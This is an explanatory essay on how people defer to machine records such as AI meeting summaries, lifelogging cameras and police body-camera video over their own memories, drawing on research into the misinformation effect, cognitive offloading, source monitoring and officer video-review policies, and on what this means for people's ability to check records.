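# Deferring to machine records over human recollection, and what that does to oversight

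## What are machine records, and how do they and human memories go wrong?

A machine record is any account of an event that a device or program captured, stored or wrote. Examples include police body camera video, a phone's location history, a server log and the notes an AI system writes after a meeting. These records now cover many events that once survived only in the memories of the people who were there. Sometimes the record and the memory disagree, and somebody has to decide which to believe.

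Suppose a buyer at a furniture company finishes a video call sure that the supplier offered delivery on the 14th *if* the deposit arrived by Monday. An AI notetaker recorded the call. Bussewitz (2026), in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, describes these as applications or devices that record, transcribe and summarise a conversation. The recap and a to-do list can arrive seconds after the call ends. The summary of the buyer's call reads "Delivery confirmed for the 14th" and doesn't mention a deposit. The buyer's manager, who was on the call but remembers little of it, accepts the summary, and after a minute's hesitation the buyer does too.

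The buyer started with a *recollection*, which is what a person can report of an event from their own memory, without consulting a record. The audio file is a *raw record*, a machine record as the device captured it. The transcript and the summary are *derived records*, because a program made them from the raw one. The summary is also an *AI-held record*, meaning one that people reach through an AI system that stores, selects, summarises or writes it. The audio would be AI-held too if people could reach it only by asking an assistant to find the passage. The manager and the buyer both showed *deference*, which means accepting the record's version because it is the record's, when one's own memory differs or is missing.

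Deference is not always a mistake. The manager did not remember the point and may have had nothing better to go on. But deference does weaken *oversight*, which here means people's ability to find out what a system or person did, judge it and correct it. If the notetaker did drop a condition, the buyer's recollection was the most likely way to discover the error. It was an *independent check*, a second source whose errors do not come from the source being checked. Once the buyer defers to the record, only the audio is left to check it against, unless the company deleted the audio after transcription.

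Whether the buyer was right to give way depends on how often, and in what manner, each kind of account fails.

### How memory fails

People recall an event by rebuilding it from the details that come to mind and their general sense of how such events go. *Source Monitoring*, an encyclopedia entry by Johnson and Mitchell on how people judge where their memories come from, cites a 1981 experiment by Brewer and Treyens in which people waited briefly in an office and later had to say what was in it. They tended to remember the books they would expect in an office, though there were none, and to leave out a skull that was there. The buyer could have added a deposit to their memory of this call in the same way, because suppliers often want one first.

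A second weakness is that memory takes in information that arrives after the event. Psychologists call this the *misinformation effect*, and the experiment most often cited for it is in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978). They showed 195 students 30 colour slides in which a red Datsun drives up to a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. About half the students saw a stop sign at the junction and the rest saw a yield sign. Straight afterwards everyone answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign (or, in the other version, the yield sign). The question named the sign they had seen for 95 students and the wrong sign for the other 100. The students then spent 20 minutes on an unrelated story before looking at pairs of slides and trying to pick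 out the one they had seen before.

Among students whose question had named the right sign, 75% picked the correct slide, compared with 41% of the misled students. Guessing would have produced 50%, so one misleading noun in a question about something else left people less accurate than if they had never seen the slides.

In a further experiment, Loftus and colleagues tested whether the misled students remembered the right sign and were just going along with the questionnaire. Afterwards they told 90 students what the study was about and asked which sign they had seen and which the questionnaire had mentioned, so that anyone who had been going along could say so. Of the misled students who had picked the wrong slide, only 12% reported having seen one sign and read about another.

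That group was small (17 people), and newer work suggests that the objection was partly right. In *The misinformation effect* (2026), Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus, ran an online version of a later experiment from the 1978 series. Participants watched an accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto and then, in a second session, read statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again got the sign wrong more often. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the researchers added answer options and had participants bet points on their answers, which gave them a reason to report what they actually believed. The researchers conclude that the effect is due partly to participants going along with the source and partly to a real memory problem.

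A buyer who goes along with a summary while privately remembering otherwise can still speak up next week, when the supplier sends an angry email. But if the buyer's memory has changed to match the summary, they no longer have a conflicting recollection to raise.

There is little doubt that the misinformation effect is real. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with about 59,000 participants, found an average effect of 0.735 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology. But individual results vary so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular case, and the analysis suggests treating the effect as a family of related phenomena. Two of its findings apply to the buyer. Warning people after they had encountered the misinformation reduced its effect. The effect was also larger in studies where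 people who saw no misinformation remembered the event well, perhaps only because there was more accurate memory to lose, so a memorable event does not guarantee protection against misinformation.

The timing of misinformation also matters. In an experiment with 648 students, Loftus and colleagues varied the delay before the test from nothing to a week, and found that a misleading question did more harm when it came just before the test than when it came just after the slides. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) explains that as the original memory fades, people get worse at noticing that new information conflicts with it. Errors in meeting summaries are therefore harder to notice, since people tend to open the summaries when they need to know what happened but no longer fully remember it. An exceptional memory doesn't seem to help. In a study described in the same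 paper, people with extraordinarily detailed recall of their own lives accepted misinformation as readily as anyone else.

People can also misremember where a detail came from. *Source monitoring* is the process by which they work this out, and they commonly make errors in it, such as believing they took a pill when they only thought about taking it. According to Johnson and Mitchell, a memory carries no label that marks it as seen, heard, read or imagined, so people infer the source from the memory's qualities. If it includes many sights and sounds, they take it for something they witnessed. This inference is mostly fast and automatic, but it can be slow and deliberate, as when someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party and then recalls that Frank was out of town that week. Mistakes become more common when two sources are similar, as a meeting and its written summary are,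 or when people are distracted or hurried as they judge.

In the field study *The effects of alcohol and co-witness information on memory reports*, participants heard another witness's account, some of it false, before answering questions. When asked afterwards where their answers had come from, 85% said only their own memory, and nobody said only the other witness. Yet participants who had repeated at least one false detail, which they could only have got from the other witness, were more likely than not to credit it to their own memory. So if a buyer reads the summary first and then says "yes, that's how I remember it", their agreement is very little evidence that the summary is accurate.

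### When a recollection is good evidence

A substantial body of research on eyewitnesses suggests that, at least under certain conditions, people should not automatically trust a record over memory as the manager did.

Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, begin with the wrongful convictions that gave memory a bad reputation. DNA testing had by then overturned 349 of them since 1989, and mistaken eyewitnesses had played a part in over 70%. Those witnesses were sure at trial, but in most cases they had not been sure when first tested. Jennifer Thompson hesitated over the photographs for nearly five minutes before saying "I think this is the guy." Police told her that she had done well, and by the trial she had no doubts. Her testimony sent Ronald Cotton to prison for more than ten years for a rape he did not commit. Wixted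 and Wells argue that the courts relied on the wrong measurement, which was the witness's confidence at trial. On a first test, with a fair lineup, no hints from the officer and an immediate statement of confidence, a witness who is very sure is usually right, and one who is unsure is at high risk of being wrong. After that, each conversation and each repeated test can raise confidence without adding any knowledge.

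The argument concerns recognising faces in police lineups, which differs from remembering a delivery date. Wixted, Mickes and Fisher, in *Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory*, extend it to what people recall in interviews, and one study they cite is close to the buyer's situation. People who had attended a meeting at a training centre for US federal investigators described it 3 to 43 days later. Of the details that the researchers could check, 87% or 88% were correct, depending on the style of interview. Victims and bystanders in eight assaults filmed by street cameras got 96% right. Accuracy was much lower for the murder of the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh, where only 58% of what the witnesses reported matched the video. The researchers on that study thought this was most likely because the witnesses had waited together and discussed the murder before the police interviewed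 them.

These figures cover only what people chose to report, so they don't measure how much people forgot. The studies also checked memories against a record, so nobody could score a detail that the camera or the meeting notes had missed. The 87% does not strictly apply to the buyer's deposit, which was remembered but not recorded. I don't expect unscored details to be far less accurate than scored ones, but these studies didn't measure that.

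Researchers also disagree about how widely the lineup result applies. Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025), in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, showed a mock crime in virtual reality headsets to 1,055 children and adults, and found that high confidence did not predict high accuracy. Very few of the adults reported high confidence, but this weakens Wixted and Wells's case less than it may seem to, since people with weak memories ought to say they are unsure. Moore, Zwemer and colleagues also list exceptions reported earlier, including culprits seen from a distance and witnesses who are poor at recognising faces. Still, Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues (2025), in *Eyewitness suspect identification*, describe an emerging consensus that confidence is related to accuracy in predictable ways that depend on how and when the witness was tested.

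For the buyer, then, the order of events matters. "I'm certain he said Monday" is decent evidence if spoken before anyone has opened the summary. A week later, after two readings of the summary and a chat with the manager, it is much weaker evidence, whichever version it supports.

### Four places where a record can fail

Machine records can go wrong during capture, storage, derivation or retrieval, the stages between an event and the person who reads the record of it. Unlike human memories, they do not fade or change in response to a colleague's suggestions.

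A machine record is incomplete from the start because a device captures only part of what happens. *Remembering through lifelogging* (Harvey, Langheinrich and Ward, 2015) compares several wearable cameras. One has a 136-degree lens that captures most of the scene but distorts the objects in it. Another has a 70-degree lens that gives natural-looking pictures but misses whatever is off to the side. Microsoft's SenseCam takes a picture every 30 seconds by default, and a privacy button stops it for four minutes. Cameras also stop recording when their batteries run out. Recall, a Windows feature that saves pictures of the user's screen for later searching, captures no audio or continuous video, according to Microsoft, and by default it skips screens that its filter classifies as sensitive. On some office machines, it can also remove a single window from a picture and keep the rest.

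Stored records can be lost or altered. When Recall reaches its space limit, it deletes the oldest pictures first, and an administrator who turns off saving also deletes the pictures already on the machine. Alteration can be harder to notice than deletion, which leaves a gap, because an altered file can look like any other.

AI systems do most of their work in the third stage, derivation. A transcription program may transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty", and a summary built on that transcript will repeat the error. A summary can also introduce errors of its own by stating something false or leaving something out. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a September 2026 paper in which Sim, Eiger and Kohno asked two consumer AI systems for factual, neutral summaries of two nearly identical animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. The first clip lasts 25 seconds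 and contains essentially one event. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

The test shows that an AI summary can repeatedly leave out the main event of a very simple scene. It doesn't establish a 95% error rate for meeting notes, because it used only two clips and summarising a video is a different task from summarising talk. Omissions are also hard to catch. A reader may object to a false statement on the page, but they will notice that a condition about a deposit is missing only if they happen to remember it.

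A search can mislead even when every saved record is accurate. The buyer who searches for "delivery date" may get a passage from the wrong call, such as February's call with the same supplier. The search may also return the sentence with the date but leave out the next one, which contains the condition. If it returns nothing, the buyer may conclude that nobody mentioned a deposit, when the program had deleted or never saved that part of the call. Microsoft tells Recall's users to describe what they are looking for as they remember it, so a mistaken memory can lead them to the wrong item, which then seems to confirm the mistake.

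Small losses at each stage add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the four stages kept a given detail intact 95% of the time and that failures at different stages were independent. The detail would then reach the reader about 81% of the time. A raw record skips the derivation stage, which is one good reason to prefer the audio to the summary when both exist.

Wixted and colleagues propose that forensic evidence counts as reliable when it comes with a valid indication of how definitive it is. A DNA report includes the odds of a chance match, and a witness on a first memory test can say "I think so" or "I'm certain". The buyer can likewise say how sure they are of a memory, but the notetaker's summary gives no such indication. It reads "Delivery confirmed for the 14th" whether the supplier said so three times or the program mistranscribed a single remark.

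### From wearable cameras to a searchable past

*Lifelogging* is the continuous and mostly automatic recording of a person's daily life. Harvey and colleagues trace it to research systems such as Steve Mann's, which at first required a large helmet and a battery pack on the belt. SenseCam, which they date to 2006, was small enough to hang round the neck. It became the main instrument for psychologists studying lifelogging, and its technology was later used in commercial cameras, the Vicon Revue and the Autographer. The Autographer could take 2,000 photographs a day.

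Those cameras mostly served as memory prompts for their wearers, who looked through the day's pictures in the evening. With the products that followed, the user increasingly asks a question about the past and the software supplies an item or an answer. People leafing through photographs still use their own memory and may notice that a picture does not fit, but they need not recall anything when the software gives them an answer.

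Microsoft's Recall is the best-known attempt to do this for everything on a computer screen. The company promoted it as a "photographic memory", but according to GeekWire (2026), criticism from security researchers led Microsoft to limit it to volunteer testers in June 2024. It reached owners of Microsoft's AI-ready Copilot+ PCs in April 2025, as a feature that users must switch on. In January 2026, a journalist at Windows Central reported that Microsoft was rethinking it. In April 2026, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it.

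A recording pendant is a small microphone worn throughout the day that picks up conversation, which software turns into transcripts and summaries. Chatbot memory draws on the user's past conversations with the chatbot. Some systems keep short notes about the user, while others search old conversations and feed the relevant parts into a new one. In either case, the user may see only the reply and have no easy way to tell which old remark it is based on, or whether the chatbot has that remark right.

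Tools that write summaries have become part of ordinary work. In October 2026, SmarterArticles cited Microsoft's Copilot writing up meetings, phones condensing news alerts, and police officers in several American states filing reports that software had drafted from body-camera audio.

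## Does keeping a record help people remember, or make them remember less?

An AI notetaker can change what the buyer remembers well before any dispute over the delivery date. Replaying the audio might remind the buyer that the supplier mentioned the deposit. But a buyer who knows that software is taking notes may listen less carefully and never memorize the condition. There is evidence for both effects, mostly from separate experiments. Studies of how records help memory have tended to use pictures of people's own lives, while studies of how they weaken it have mostly used lists of words or facts.

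### Pictures that bring back a day

In *Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past?*, Sellen and colleagues (2007) tested the claim that lifelogging devices support memory, which the devices' makers had mostly backed with anecdotes. They lent 19 undergraduates a SenseCam, a wearable camera, for two days, from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. The camera automatically took an average of 643 pictures a day, and the students pressed a button to take others. For comparison, the researchers used the days just before and after, when the students wore no camera.

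Three or ten days later, the students had two minutes to write down what they could recall of half a day. They ticked "remember" for an event if they could put themselves back in the scene, "know" if they had worked out that it must have happened (for example, because a music lesson always falls on a Tuesday), or "guess". Then they put ten pictures in order and had two more minutes to add to their account. The pictures were their own for a camera day and another student's for a comparison day. Ten of the students took a similar test after four months.

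Students recalled more additional events after seeing their own pictures than after seeing someone else's. Their own pictures also helped them work out what must have happened, and helped as much after four months as after three days. The researchers suspect that pictures revive less real recollection as people forget, but the experiment was too small to settle that.

For oversight, the difference between remembering and knowing matters more than the size of the benefit. If the audio makes the buyer remember the supplier's remark, the memory may include things the microphone missed, such as the supplier holding up a calendar. But if the buyer only "knows" about the remark from the recording, the buyer can't expose an error in the recording. If other records work like SenseCam pictures, people who go back to old ones will, as the years pass, increasingly know what happened rather than remember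 it, and they may not notice the change.

The experiment had several weaknesses. Only 15 students gave complete data, and nobody could check whether the events they reported had happened. The ordering task could be scored, and students did better than chance with their own pictures but not with a stranger's. Wearing the camera also made the days more memorable. At the longer delays, students recalled more from the camera days than from the comparison days even before they saw a picture, partly because people had stopped to ask about the odd device around their necks. The researchers recommend that future studies have people wear the camera on the comparison days too.

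People with memory impairments may have more to gain. A diary helps only if its owner remembers to write in it and later to read it, whereas a wearable camera requires much less remembering. Silva, Pinho and colleagues examined 25 studies in *A critical review of the effects of wearable cameras on memory* and found general acceptance that the cameras are useful in rehabilitation. But only a few of those studies had focused on recollection. Silva and colleagues want to know whether a picture only lets patients conclude that they were there, or also brings back thoughts, feelings and details that it doesn't show.

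Silva and colleagues give a reason to expect that looking at images from SenseCam, a wearable camera, could restore memories. Some patients seem to have stored memories that they can't reach because they have trouble producing their own cues. Someone with Alzheimer's disease may fail to recall a word from a list but still recognise it on sight, or recall it with the right prompt. A picture might supply the missing cue. Other researchers have described patients and volunteers who suddenly remembered a great deal while looking through SenseCam images. But Silva and colleagues call for better control conditions and more attention to sample size. They also distinguish restoring a memory from compensating for its loss. A patient who can look up yesterday's lunch is better off, but may still not remember eating it.

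Healthy people might hope for a more modest benefit, such as remembering a day better after briefly reviewing it. In *Pixel Memories*, Elagroudy, Rzayev and colleagues (2025) tested this for a month with 11 people, who wore a clip-on camera that took a picture every 30 seconds. Software condensed each day into a time-lapse of under a minute. Participants watched the time-lapses for only half of the days, each on the following day. Once a week, in a laboratory, they typed as many of the week's events as they could in four minutes and gave a time for each. They then looked for a matching picture among thousands on a wall of six large screens.

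Participants recalled about as many events from days with a summary as from days without one, and they were about as accurate on the times. The summaries also didn't make them forget the events left out. With so few participants, this is weak evidence of no effect. The data favoured no effect over some effect by about 2.5 to 1 for the number of events recalled, and by only 1.7 to 1 for accuracy.

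This does not contradict the SenseCam result. Sellen's students saw the pictures just before they wrote, while these participants had watched the time-lapse up to a week earlier. A record can prompt a memory at the moment of recall without strengthening it for later. The time-lapses may also have been poor, since only about half of the events people recalled were related to the pictures the software had picked. Everyone wore the camera every day, so the trial tested the effect of reviewing a record, not of making one.

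Participants also overestimated the accuracy of the times they gave in 75% of cases, and underestimated it in under 3%. The scoring was strict, because a fully correct answer needed a start time before the picture's timestamp and an end time after it. Still, their confidence was higher on average for correct times (76 out of 100) than for wrong ones (57).

### What people don't store when they expect a record

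*Cognitive offloading* means using an external aid, such as a shopping list, file or camera, to make a mental task less demanding. Modern worry about it dates largely from *Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011). In the best-known of the paper's four studies, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer had erased the statements later recalled more of them than those who believed it had saved them. The research also suggested that people who expect to look something up remember where to find it better than they remember the thing itself.

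Nobody in the study used the internet, despite the paper's title. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, noted this at the time and added that writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same effect.

The replication record is mixed and easy to misread. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replication attempts, lists one attempt, by Camerer and colleagues in 2018, and marks it as failed. But that attempt appears to have rerun a different part of the paper, in which people who had just faced hard questions were slow to name the colour of computer-related words, supposedly because they were already thinking about computers. Loterre, a French database of scientific terms, lists a 2020 replication by Hesselmann that also found no conclusive evidence for this effect. Neither failure is strong evidence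 on whether saving a fact makes people forget it.

Researchers at a meeting of the Association for Psychological Science reported failing repeatedly to reproduce the finding about saved and erased statements, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. *Misplacing Memory* (Blaskovits, Jenkins and colleagues, 2021) cites an online study by Marsh and Rajaram (2019) that also found no significant difference. Marsh and Rajaram suspected that their participants didn't believe a computer really deletes anything.

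Later work suggests that the effect depends on whether people believe the record will be saved. According to the title of a 2021 paper by Schooler and Storm, also on Loterre's list, people remember saved information less well "if the saving process is perceived as reliable". The effect appeared when practice rounds had shown participants that saving worked, but not when they had shown that it didn't. This is a problem for oversight, because the more reliable a notetaker is, the less reason its users have to pay attention, which leaves them poorly placed to catch its rare errors.

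In *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability*, Kelly and Risko (2022) built up this trust over three rounds, then removed the record in a fourth. In two online experiments with 200 people in total, participants saw 20 words one at a time and typed each into a list, moving on whenever they were ready. Fifteen seconds after the last word, they were asked to type as many as they could. In the first three rounds, the saved list was on the screen during the test, so they could copy it. In the fourth, it was missing. Half of the participants had been warned before that round began, and the other half found out at the test.

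Participants who had expected to have the list recalled 24% of the words in the first experiment and 26% in the second. Those who knew they would not have it recalled 47% and 43%.

Kelly and Risko's explanation is that people study less when they expect to have the file. Warned participants spent between half and three-quarters of a second longer on each word than they had in the round before, while the others carried on at much the same pace. In the first experiment, 82% of the warned group described using a memory strategy, such as stringing the words into a story, compared with 40% of the group that expected the list. (In the second experiment these figures were 55% and 27%.)

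Studying less explains only part of the gap in recall. Statistically, the change in study time accounted for about a fifth to a quarter of the gap, and the use of a strategy for roughly 40%. Those shares may overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The rest could be effort that neither measure picked up. It could also come from the test itself, because people who suddenly discover that their list is gone may be too flustered to recall what they did store. If so, the experiment somewhat overstates the loss for the buyer, who has time to think about what the supplier said.

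In earlier experiments that Kelly and Risko describe, people who expected to have a list still remembered its general theme and any item that stood out, but they remembered the exact items less well, especially those near the beginning. Meetings differ from word lists, but if the same holds there, the buyer would remember that the call was about delivery and went well, and would be more likely to forget "if the deposit arrives by Monday". A summary can easily omit such a condition too. The person and the notetaker could then miss the same detail, which would make the person a weak independent check. Tampering with a saved list would also be harder to detect, because its owner would remember less of the original to compare it with.

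Offloading also has a benefit. In three experiments, Storm and Stone (2015) found that people who saved one file before studying another remembered more of the second file than people who had not saved the first. Saving probably let them stop holding on to the first file's contents, which would otherwise have interfered with learning the second. Like the drawback, the benefit depended on trust, and it disappeared when saving was unreliable.

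A buyer who trusts the notetaker to record the delivery terms may take in more of the discussion about prices that follows. That is often worthwhile, but the details people leave to the record are the ones they remember least well, and someone may later need to check the record on those details.

### Photographs and body cameras

Taking a photograph can also weaken memory for its subject. Blaskovits and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which Henkel had people tour a museum, photographing some objects and only looking at others. They later remembered fewer of the objects they had photographed, and fewer details about them, even with extra time to look before taking the picture.

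Taking a photo can impair memory even when people know the photo won't last. Soares and Storm tested this in 2018 with Snapchat, a messaging app whose photos disappear within seconds. Participants remembered photographed paintings less well than paintings they had only viewed, whether or not the photo would survive. The same happened in a second study, in which participants knew they would have to delete the photos themselves. These results are hard to explain by offloading, the obvious idea that people no longer need to remember what the camera has recorded, because nobody can rely on a photo that is about to vanish. Soares and Storm concluded that handling the camera may pull people's attention away from what is in front of them.

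The two explanations lead to different predictions about automatic recorders. If the harm comes from handling a device, a body camera or an AI notetaker that runs by itself should do little damage. If it comes from relying on the record, an automatic recorder could be worse than a camera, because it is supposed to keep everything. The SenseCam study offers a hint, but it wasn't a clean test of this question. Automatic pictures helped the students remember more events than pictures they had chosen to take, the opposite of what Sellen and colleagues had predicted. They doubted that taking pictures had harmed memory, since the students often talked about the occasions when they had done so. People may photograph events they would have remembered anyway.

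Blaskovits and colleagues, at Carleton University in Ottawa, tested an automatic recorder in much more realistic conditions. They sent 50 serving police officers, one at a time, into a mock flat to deal with a man who had broken his probation. Loud music was playing, the flat smelled of marijuana, and knives and a sledgehammer were lying about. The man threatened to kill himself with a knife and eventually pulled out a gun and fired, and the officers fired back. They wore vests that could give them an electric shock if he "hit" them. Their heart rates peaked at an average of 149 beats a minute.

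Of the 50 officers, 26 wore a body camera. The researchers had told them they could watch the footage before writing their report, but then said a technical fault had ruined it. The other 24 had no camera and knew they would have to rely on memory. All 50 filled in their force's standard form, and the researchers checked each detail against video from several angles.

The cameras made no significant difference. Among the 46 officers in the analysis, those with a camera reported an average of 93 details and those without reported 89. About 88% of the details were accurate in both groups. Both groups also made similar numbers of errors and invented a similar number of things that never happened, between four and five each.

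Officers' scores varied so much that they are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 15 fewer details with a camera to about 23 more. If wearing a camera had halved recall, as expecting a file nearly did in Kelly and Risko's first experiment, the researchers would almost certainly have seen it, but they could easily have missed a loss of 10%. They also couldn't count what the officers saw and failed to mention, and for practical reasons they didn't assign everyone to a group at random.

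Officers may differ from students with word lists because their training teaches them to scan a room for danger and to write detailed notes that may end up in court. They also had much more reason to pay attention to a man with a gun, whether or not their camera was recording, than students have to memorise 20 unrelated words.

But trust may explain this result better than training does. These officers came from a force that didn't use body cameras, and a researcher attached the camera and switched it on. They had no experience of relying on its footage, and some may have doubted that it would be any good. Schooler and Storm's result suggests that people in this position wouldn't offload much. Blaskovits and colleagues raise this possibility too, writing that officers do not "(yet)" use the cameras in this way. The cameras may even have encouraged some officers to take more care, since footage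 could later contradict them. An experiment with officers who have worn cameras for years would be a much better guide to what happens once cameras become routine.

The buyer resembles the officers in some ways and the students in others. A delivery date matters more than a random word, and the buyer may have to answer for a mistake. But buyers aren't usually trained to give evidence, a video call rarely demands as much attention as a gunman, and the notetaker has probably worked well many times before.

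### Remembering work done with a chatbot

An AI system can add material of its own as well as record what people say, which raises the question of whether people can later tell what came from them. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people to come up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the sea, and then to write a sentence explaining each one. Participants had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. When they used it, they had to paste in its words and could only delete from them, so that they couldn't type their own text instead.

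About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence, they said whether they had worked on it. If they had, they also said whether the idea and the wording had come from them alone or with AI support, and how confident they were.

Participants were good at recognising their work, but the chatbot made them somewhat worse at it. They recognised about 98% of the items that they had produced entirely alone and 88% of those where the chatbot had helped with both the idea and the sentence. They had much more trouble with where an idea had come from, as these estimates from Zindulka and colleagues show:

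| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Confidence about the idea's source (out of 100) | Correct about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 85 | 92% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% | 80 | 79% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% | 80 | 80% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% | 79 | 89% |

When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, participants did worse than chance at identifying whose idea it was, though their confidence was 80 out of 100. A likely reason is that the test showed them only the sentence. Many said they had used writing style as a clue, and someone who recognises their own style may well assume the idea was theirs too. Witnesses make the same kind of error, called a source-monitoring error, when they mistake a detail from someone else for their own memory.

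This could happen at the furniture company. The buyer reads the AI summary, emails the warehouse in their own words, and finds the email a week later. The email looks like a record of what the buyer remembered after the call. The manager might count it as a second source that agrees with the summary, even though the buyer based it on the summary.

The experiment measured recognition and attribution, so it doesn't show how much of the content people could have recalled unaided. People also have less to remember after pasting text from a chatbot than after a long argument with it. Zindulka and colleagues mention a study of recall by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in which people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no help. Those who used the language model recalled less of their own essays, and recordings of their brain activity showed weaker engagement. The sample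 was small, so the result needs replication. "Forgetting" may also be the wrong word, since a person who never composed a sentence had little chance to learn it.

### One lost detail, a weaker memory and less trust in it

The evidence is very uneven across three claims, each of which people often infer from the one before: "I forget what I save", "technology is ruining my memory" and "nobody trusts their own memory any more".

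The best-supported claim is that people remember less of a particular item when they count on having a record of it. The effect was large in Kelly and Risko's experiments, and it plausibly depends on trust in the record. It is much less certain how far the effect extends to events that people care about, given the result with the police officers.

None of these experiments measured whether keeping records weakens memory overall, which would be a different kind of harm. To measure that, researchers would have to test how well people remember things that nobody recorded, before and after years of heavy recording, and compare them with similar people who recorded little. The SenseCam study's four-month follow-up tested only memory of the same few days, not memory ability in general.

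These experiments offer some indirect evidence against a quick decline in memory. Kelly and Risko's warned participants had relied on the list for three rounds, but once they knew it would be gone, they recalled nearly twice as much as the others. They could still memorise words but hadn't been doing so. In the month-long lifelogging trial by Elagroudy and colleagues, the number of events that people recalled stayed about the same from one weekly session to the next, and the data favoured "no change" by about 4 to 1. But the trial had only 11 participants and no group without cameras, and a month is very short compared with a working life. These experiments also don't settle whether professionals lose a skill, such as reading a scan, when a machine takes it over.

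Losing trust in one's own memory would matter most for deference, and the evidence for that effect is mixed. Looking things up seems to make people more sure of themselves. PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes an experiment in which people who wrote down their own answers to questions before searching on Google were less confident in their abilities, and expected to know less on a future test, than people who searched straight away. Those who searched straight away seem to have mistaken some of what they found online for their own knowledge. Participants in the lifelogging and chatbot studies were also overconfident.

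But someone can trust their memory in general and still defer to a record that conflicts with it. Elagroudy and colleagues cite research by Adams and colleagues in which eyewitnesses wore chest cameras and later looked through the pictures. Some changed true testimony because they couldn't find a picture to support it. Elagroudy and colleagues did not see a similar effect from the daily summaries in their own trial, where participants had no testimony to defend. The buyer is more like the eyewitnesses, having deferred to a summary that merely left out the deposit.

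## What happens when police officers watch their video before giving an account?

The eyewitnesses who changed true testimony because they couldn't find a supporting picture were students imagining themselves as police officers. Real officers face the same temptation after a shooting or a violent arrest, and police forces have to decide whether officers should describe the event before or after watching the body-camera video. The dispute over that choice has prompted some of the most direct experiments on how people treat their recollection of an event after seeing a raw record of it.

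The US Department of Justice's *Officer Review of Body-Worn Camera Recordings After an Incident* describes three policies. Under a *watch-first* policy, officers may view their video before they write a report or give a statement. Under a *two-step* policy, they give an account from memory, then watch the video and add a supplement marking what they changed. Under a *no-viewing* policy, the rarest of the three, they never watch it. The debate is mostly between watch-first and two-step policies, and mostly about "critical incidents" such as shootings.

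### Why the law cares what the officer perceived

In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that an officer's use of force is lawful if it was objectively reasonable in the circumstances the officer faced, whatever the officer's motives. Courts must judge it "from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene" and not with hindsight. An officer's sincere belief doesn't by itself make the force reasonable, but a jury needs to know what the officer saw and heard to decide what a reasonable officer would have done with the same information.

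Kathy Pezdek, a psychologist who studies eyewitness memory, gives an example in Claremont Graduate University's *Using Virtual Reality to Shed Light on the Provocative Subject*. On a dark street, a suspect pulls something from a pocket. The officer mistakes it for a gun and draws a firearm, but the video shows a phone. If the officer writes a report before watching the video, the officer will report seeing what looked like a gun, and a court can then ask whether that was a reasonable mistake. Watching the video first may leave the officer unsure what the object looked like at the time.

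Watching first could also help an officer who did something wrong. The Department of Justice quotes a hypothetical case from the researchers Blaskovits and Bennell, in which the video shows a gun that the officer never noticed. After watching, the officer could claim that the gun was the reason for shooting. Officers who haven't seen the video have to commit to an account that it may contradict, which makes the account a much better test of their honesty. None of the experiments below tested deliberate lying, so they don't show how often this would matter.

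### Watching improves accuracy, but watching first adds little

Dawes and colleagues (2015) had 11 officers wear cameras in staged use-of-force incidents, write a report, and then revise it after seeing the video. According to the Department of Justice, the first drafts contained an average of 2.6 minor errors, 5.4 moderate ones and 0.9 major ones, and the officers corrected them all. Adams, Paterson and MacDougall (2020), in *Law and (rec)order*, describe the same experiment but say that some errors remained. No comparison group revised its reports without the video, so some of the corrections may have come from officers rereading their reports.

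Larger experiments have produced similar results. Boivin and Gendron (2022) put 362 police recruits through a simulated incident, and those who reviewed their video made fewer factual errors in their reports.

Adams and colleagues ran the experiment that best separates the effect of watching footage from the effect of watching it before giving an account. They showed 97 students a two-minute virtual reality scene in which two men steal a woman's purse in a bar. The students could look in any direction, while a virtual camera on their chest recorded whatever was in front of it. A week later, half of the students wrote a statement from memory. Then half of each group watched their own footage, and the rest watched part of a nature documentary. Finally, those who had already written a statement could revise it, and the others wrote their first.

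The final statements, which the researchers scored against the full scene, came out like this:

| What the students did | Correct details | Wrong details | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote, watched own footage, revised | 42.3 | 0.8 | 98% |
| Watched own footage, wrote | 47.1 | 1.0 | 97% |
| Wrote, watched documentary, revised | 29.0 | 3.5 | 89% |
| Watched documentary, wrote | 29.1 | 2.9 | 91% |

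Watching their own footage helped the students a great deal. But those who wrote their accounts first and revised them after watching ended up about as accurate as those who watched first. The difference of five correct details between the two groups could easily have been due to chance.

A field experiment with Dutch police officers supports this. Vredeveldt and Kesteloo, two of the researchers, describe a training exercise in which about 100 officers worked in pairs to arrest a somewhat aggressive suspect. Shortly afterwards, each officer wrote a report, either before or after watching the video. According to the Department of Justice, the two groups' reports didn't differ significantly in accuracy or amount of information. When the officers who had written first watched the video and revised their reports, the reports became significantly more accurate and more complete.

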